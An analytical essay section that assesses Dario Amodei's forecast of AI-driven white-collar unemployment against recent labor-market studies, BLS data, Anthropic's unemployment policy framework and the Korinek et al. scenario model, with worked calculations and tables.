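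The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) blames a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which employers keep the workers they have and newcomers struggle to get in. But another St. Louis Fed paper, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, attributes about a third of the rise in young workers' unemployment to AI-related changes in demand. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) supports the business-cycle explanation by noting that hiring also slowed for teenagers' seasonal jobs, which AI hardly affects. Torsten Slok, one of the economists Amodei had credited in May, was asking by June "where is the AI jobs crisis?", according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson's reply to the doubters was modest: "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

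A general slowdown probably explains much of the early decline. It doesn't explain as well why the gap between exposed and other young workers kept growing for more than three years, including when interest rates were falling.

### Recent graduates

If AI is making first jobs harder to get, new graduates should be among the first affected. SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. But a weaker job market for everyone would also raise that rate, so it is more useful to compare it with the rate for other workers.

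Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, made that comparison for June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because a new class enters the market then, and looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group didn't spike compared with the previous four summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when they included graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but it still hadn't increased significantly.

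This is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that AI has already shut graduates out of work. It doesn't directly contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed in both the survey and the official rate.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, writing for Anthropic in March 2026, tested whether unemployment was rising faster among workers whose jobs AI can do. They built a measure called observed exposure, which counts tasks that a language model could speed up and that people use Claude for at work. The measure gives augmentation half the weight of full automation. Computer programmers score highest, with 75% of their tasks covered, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

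The researchers then used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have zero exposure. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar version of the Great Recession, in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3% to 6%. It would easily have detected job losses on the scale Amodei described. If the most exposed 10% of workers all lost their jobs, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%.

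SIEPR reached a similar result with a different measure of exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

Massenkoff and McCrory did find weak evidence of slower hiring among young workers. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds who start a job in an occupation with no AI exposure has stayed at about 2% a month. The rate at which they start jobs in highly exposed occupations has been about 14% lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such drop. TechInformed noted that Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts on 8 March because its labels were swapped, which made the first version show the opposite result.

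In his July essay, McCrory updated the comparison with newer data and still found no relative worsening. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one vacancy for every unemployed person, and postings for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025. He acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, "at least not because of AI." He said he would reconsider if unemployment rose faster in exposed jobs than in others, or if human expertise started to matter less when people work with AI agents.

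Lichtenberg read this as evidence against the idea that AI is a general substitute for labor. It does weaken the claim that AI is already replacing workers wholesale, but Amodei had agreed in January that AI probably wasn't doing so. Amodei and McCrory disagree more about what comes next, and McCrory's prediction only runs to July 2027.

### What the official rate leaves out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December, put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier and 4.2% in May 2025. But employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which pointed to interest rates and inflation. Financial firms have shed 129,000 jobs since May 2025, the month of Amodei's interview, though the BLS report doesn't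 give a cause.

Unemployment fell over the year even though slightly fewer people had jobs. The share of people aged 16 and over who were working or looking for work dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. Had it stayed at 62.5%, with the same number employed, the labor force would have been 172.4 million and the unemployment rate would have been

(172.4 − 163.6) / 172.4 ≈ 5.1%

The drop from 4.5% to 4.0% is therefore not a sign of stronger hiring. It also doesn't mean that AI pushed a million people out of the labor force. Some of them retired, and the number of people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job fell in November.

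A job that an employer never opens is even harder to detect. Suppose a bank usually hires 100 graduates as analysts and this year hires 80. Of the other 20, eight go to graduate school, seven take jobs in shops and restaurants, and five keep looking. Only those five count as unemployed, and they don't raise the unemployment rate for analysts because they have never worked as analysts. Massenkoff and McCrory give this as a reason why slower hiring may not show up in their main result, so they looked at job starts separately. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) alongside the unemployment rate.

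### Eighteen months into a five-year forecast

Amodei said one to five years, so by November 2026 only six months of that four-year range had passed. A simple calculation shows how little a quiet start should change anyone's mind. Suppose that in May 2025 someone gave his unemployment forecast a 30% chance of coming true, and thought that if it did, the rise was equally likely to begin at any point in the range. Even if the forecast was right, there was then an 87.5% chance of seeing no rise by now. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

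(0.30 × 0.875) / (0.30 × 0.875 + 0.70) ≈ 0.27

So their confidence should fall from 30% to about 27%. The drop should be larger for someone who expected the trouble to start early, and very small for someone who expected it in 2029.

If McCrory is right about the year to July 2027, unemployment would have to rise from around 4% to at least 10% in the remaining 34 months for Amodei's forecast to come true. A rise that fast is possible, since unemployment went from 5% to 10% in the Great Recession of 2007–2009, but a financial crisis caused that increase.

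## Anthropic's Economic Futures Program and what its economists' model implies

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that "the first step is warn." On 27 June, Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Futures Program, which offered grants of up to $50,000 for empirical studies of AI's economic effects. The company also invited policy proposals for symposia planned for Washington in September and London in November, and said it would expand its Economic Index into datasets that track AI use over time.

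In June 2026, Anthropic committed much larger sums: $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund for trials and evaluations of public policies, and $150 million to a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, noted that the company gave few details about the research fund. The fellowships are the most closely related to Amodei's warning, but they are small compared with the number of jobs he said AI could eliminate. At $50,000 per fellow, $150 million would support 3,000 people for a year, while half of all entry-level white-collar jobs is roughly 10 million.

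### A policy for each level of unemployment

Anthropic published a policy framework at the same time, with proposals for three levels of unemployment. With unemployment at about 5%, Anthropic wants every American to have an investment account, which could hold shares in AI companies. It also suggests wage insurance, which would temporarily top up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Companies that keep their staff and move them into different roles when they adopt AI would get tax credits.

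At about 10%, the priority is longer unemployment benefits. Anthropic also proposes monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits and for new entrants who have looked for work without success. New entrants matter most for Amodei's forecast, since graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance. At this level, the company would also support government rules to slow displacement, as long as they applied to every firm.

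Anthropic considers new taxes only if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. This is a retreat from 2025, when Amodei floated a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model. He called the tax a reasonable solution and acknowledged that it was "not in my economic interest". A year later, Anthropic lists levies on AI use among possible revenue sources but gives no rate. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for unemployment that high, so Huamani's headline goes too far.

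The order of the proposals suits a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, because taxes on its product would come last, and only after a labor market disaster. The investment accounts could help Anthropic if the government buys the AI shares, or hurt it if the companies have to give them away. According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, an interviewer asked McCrory why a company trying to make money has an economics lab. He began by saying that Anthropic evidently cared about more than advancing the technology. His work is better evidence of independence than that answer, because he had already published data showing that AI hadn't raised unemployment.

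### How AI leads to unemployment in the model

McCrory and four other economists published a model in September 2026 that shows what it would take for unemployment to reach Amodei's range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, where AI can do some of the work. The rest are in occupations where AI does none of the work, such as electricians and cooks.

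Like Huang, the economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide with an interactive version of the model, gives the example of a nurse. AI might order the ward's supplies by itself and help her draft discharge instructions, but she still has to bathe the patients.

The economists first estimate how much of people's work involves AI. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of cases in which people use it for those tasks. For mid-2026 they estimate 14% and 10%, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of all work. In their extreme scenario for 2030, the figures are 50% and 60%, so AI is involved in 30% of all work.

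Next, they separate automation from augmentation and allow for new tasks that AI creates for people. The share of work that people lose is

work involving AI × share automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

In the extreme scenario this is 0.30 × 0.90 × 1 = 27%. In the modest scenario it is 0.04 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1%. AI is involved in 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario, but it displaces 27 times as much, because companies use it mainly to replace people and no new tasks appear.

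Demand for cognitive workers falls, but by less than the share of work that AI automates. In the extreme scenario, AI automates about 43% of cognitive work, while cognitive employment drops by 21.5%. Employment falls less because cheap AI makes the economy larger, which increases demand for the work that people still do.

How far this protects jobs depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, which also determines whether the Jevons paradox applies. The economists set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, which is too low to keep all the workers busy. They acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. If the elasticity is above 1, augmentation would create cognitive jobs, although automation would still remove them. Some economists who reviewed the draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

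Two kinds of delay turn the lower demand into unemployment. Pay in cognitive work falls slowly, so employers lay off people they might have kept at a lower wage. Those workers then have trouble moving into growing occupations, because a software engineer, for example, can't become an electrician in a month.

The economists model this difficulty by discounting a cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work. In normal times, such a search counts for 17% as much as a search within cognitive work, a figure they calculated from US survey data on job changes. They cut it to 4% in the extreme scenario, partly because many people would be looking at once. No one can check the 4% figure yet, because AI hasn't displaced enough workers.

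| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside cognitive work | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Economic growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
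| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, unemployment in the model would be 3.8%. Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, where it ends up near the bottom of that range.

In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls from 60% to 56% in four years, almost as large a drop as the United States had in the four decades after 1980. But unemployment doesn't spike, and at 4.6%, only the mildest measures in Anthropic's framework would apply.

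### How likely the extreme scenario is

Korinek and colleagues don't give probabilities for their scenarios, but some of the assumptions can be compared with current data. One scenario has AI's share of work growing from 1.4% to 30%, about twentyfold, in three and a half years. Anthropic says this would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, along with very fast adoption. Some reviewers thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data.

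The assumption about automation is closer to present conditions. In 2025 the Economic Index classified about half of the use of Claude's chat app as automation, and about three quarters of the use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. But Claude's heaviest users may not be typical employers.

Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. McCrory's prediction that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027 could therefore come true even in the extreme scenario, so its coming true would do little to rule that scenario out. Data on the model's inputs should be informative sooner. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing.

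The economists also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. They then ran each person's answers through the model instead of asking respondents to forecast unemployment.

The median result was unemployment of 4.6%, the same as in the substantial scenario, even though the median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for only 40% of what it could do, and to automate only about half of that. About 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

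The survey measures what the public believes. Its unemployment figure comes from the minority of respondents, 3,259 people, who answered all five questions, so the figure leaves out anyone who was unsure about even one.

### Pay cuts instead of unemployment

The unemployment figure in the extreme scenario depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. The economists assume that each year pay moves halfway to the wage at which employers would hire everyone. They also tried other speeds, keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

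| Share of the pay gap that closes each year | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers | Unemployment among all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 50% | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 25% | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 10% | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The same technology can therefore produce unemployment of 3.1% or 15.2%. If pay adjusts immediately, nearly all office workers keep working but earn 42% less than they would have without AI, while pay in other occupations is 70% higher. Amodei's unemployment forecast would be wrong in that case. A government that looked only at the unemployment rate, the main trigger in Anthropic's framework, would conclude that the labor market was healthier than today's and miss the harm to office workers' pay.

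The evidence on how quickly pay adjusts is mixed. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which supports the bottom rows of the table. Pay for new hires follows productivity much more closely. Entry-level workers are nearly all new hires, so AI may hurt them more than their older colleagues through low starting salaries.

### Fast growth with high unemployment

Within days of Amodei describing to Axios a future with 10% growth and 20% of people jobless, CNN's newsletter asked how the economy could grow so fast if the jobless couldn't afford to buy anything. The labor economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN that the combination would take "a 30% jump in labor productivity", which he called "wildly unprecedented". Productivity grew by only 2% to 3% when companies adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

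A simple calculation gives about the same figure. Suppose output grows by 10% in one year while the employed share of the labor force falls from 95.8% to 80%. Output per worker then has to be

1.10 × 95.8 / 80 ≈ 1.32

times its old level, a rise of 32%. If the job losses took five years, with 10% growth in each, productivity would have to rise by about 14% a year. That is easier to imagine than 32%, but still several times faster than in the computer era.

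The extreme scenario shows that high growth and high unemployment can occur together. Growth reaches 15.4% while 11.9% of workers are unemployed, because machines produce the additional output and their owners receive the income. GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. The whole gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

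This doesn't fully answer CNN's question about who would buy the output. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and lead to further layoffs. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, described such a spiral in a speculative essay in February 2026, in which displaced office workers spend less and companies whose profits suffer invest in still more AI. Fortune (2026) explained the essay's term "ghost GDP" as output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among consumers. In Citrini's scenario, unemployment passes 10% and the economy collapses instead of booming.

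Owners could keep demand up by investing their income. The extreme scenario requires enormous investment, since the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. The economists put capital at about 3.5 times annual output, so the addition would be worth roughly $66 trillion, or about two years of current US GDP. Most of it would be built after 2027. They concede that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that investors worldwide can finance computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two. If investors respond much less strongly, GDP ends up 21% higher rather than 32%.

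The objection is therefore a better argument against 10% growth than against high unemployment. If consumers stop spending and investors don't make up the difference, growth will be lower and more people will lose their jobs.

Amodei's combination also has less growth and more unemployment than the extreme scenario. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a milder version, which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* reported as growth of 5% to 10% with 10% unemployment. In the model, growth of 5.4% comes with unemployment of only 4.6%. For the model's results to get closer to Amodei's figures, AI would have to take over a lot of work while saving relatively little on each task. The number of people displaced depends mainly on how much work AI takes over, while growth also depends on how much cheaper the work becomes.

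If growth reaches the level in the extreme scenario, there would be enough money to compensate the people who lose out. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Amodei's 3% token tax couldn't pay for this, because it would raise only a third of the amount even if AI companies' revenue equaled the entire GDP.

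### What the model can't test

The extreme scenario is milder in one important way than Amodei's idea of a general labor substitute, because AI in the model can't do any work outside cognitive occupations. Displaced office workers can therefore always move into other jobs if they can get hired. The economists also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which Amodei expects to make physical work a less dependable alternative. If he is right about robots, unemployment could be higher than in the model.

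Another simplification has the opposite effect. In the model, everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. The official unemployment rate doesn't count people who stop looking, so it could be lower than the model's for the same number of jobs lost.

The model can't test the first part of Amodei's forecast, the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, because it doesn't separate jobs by seniority. Its totals do give a rough sense of scale. If a fifth of cognitive jobs are entry-level, half of those jobs are 10% of cognitive employment. The 21.5% fall in the extreme scenario is large enough to include that loss, but the 3.9% fall in the substantial scenario would equal only about a fifth of entry-level jobs even if every job lost were entry-level. These are net figures, however, so if companies stopped hiring graduates and hired the same number of experienced people instead, half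 of all entry-level jobs could disappear without changing the model's employment total.
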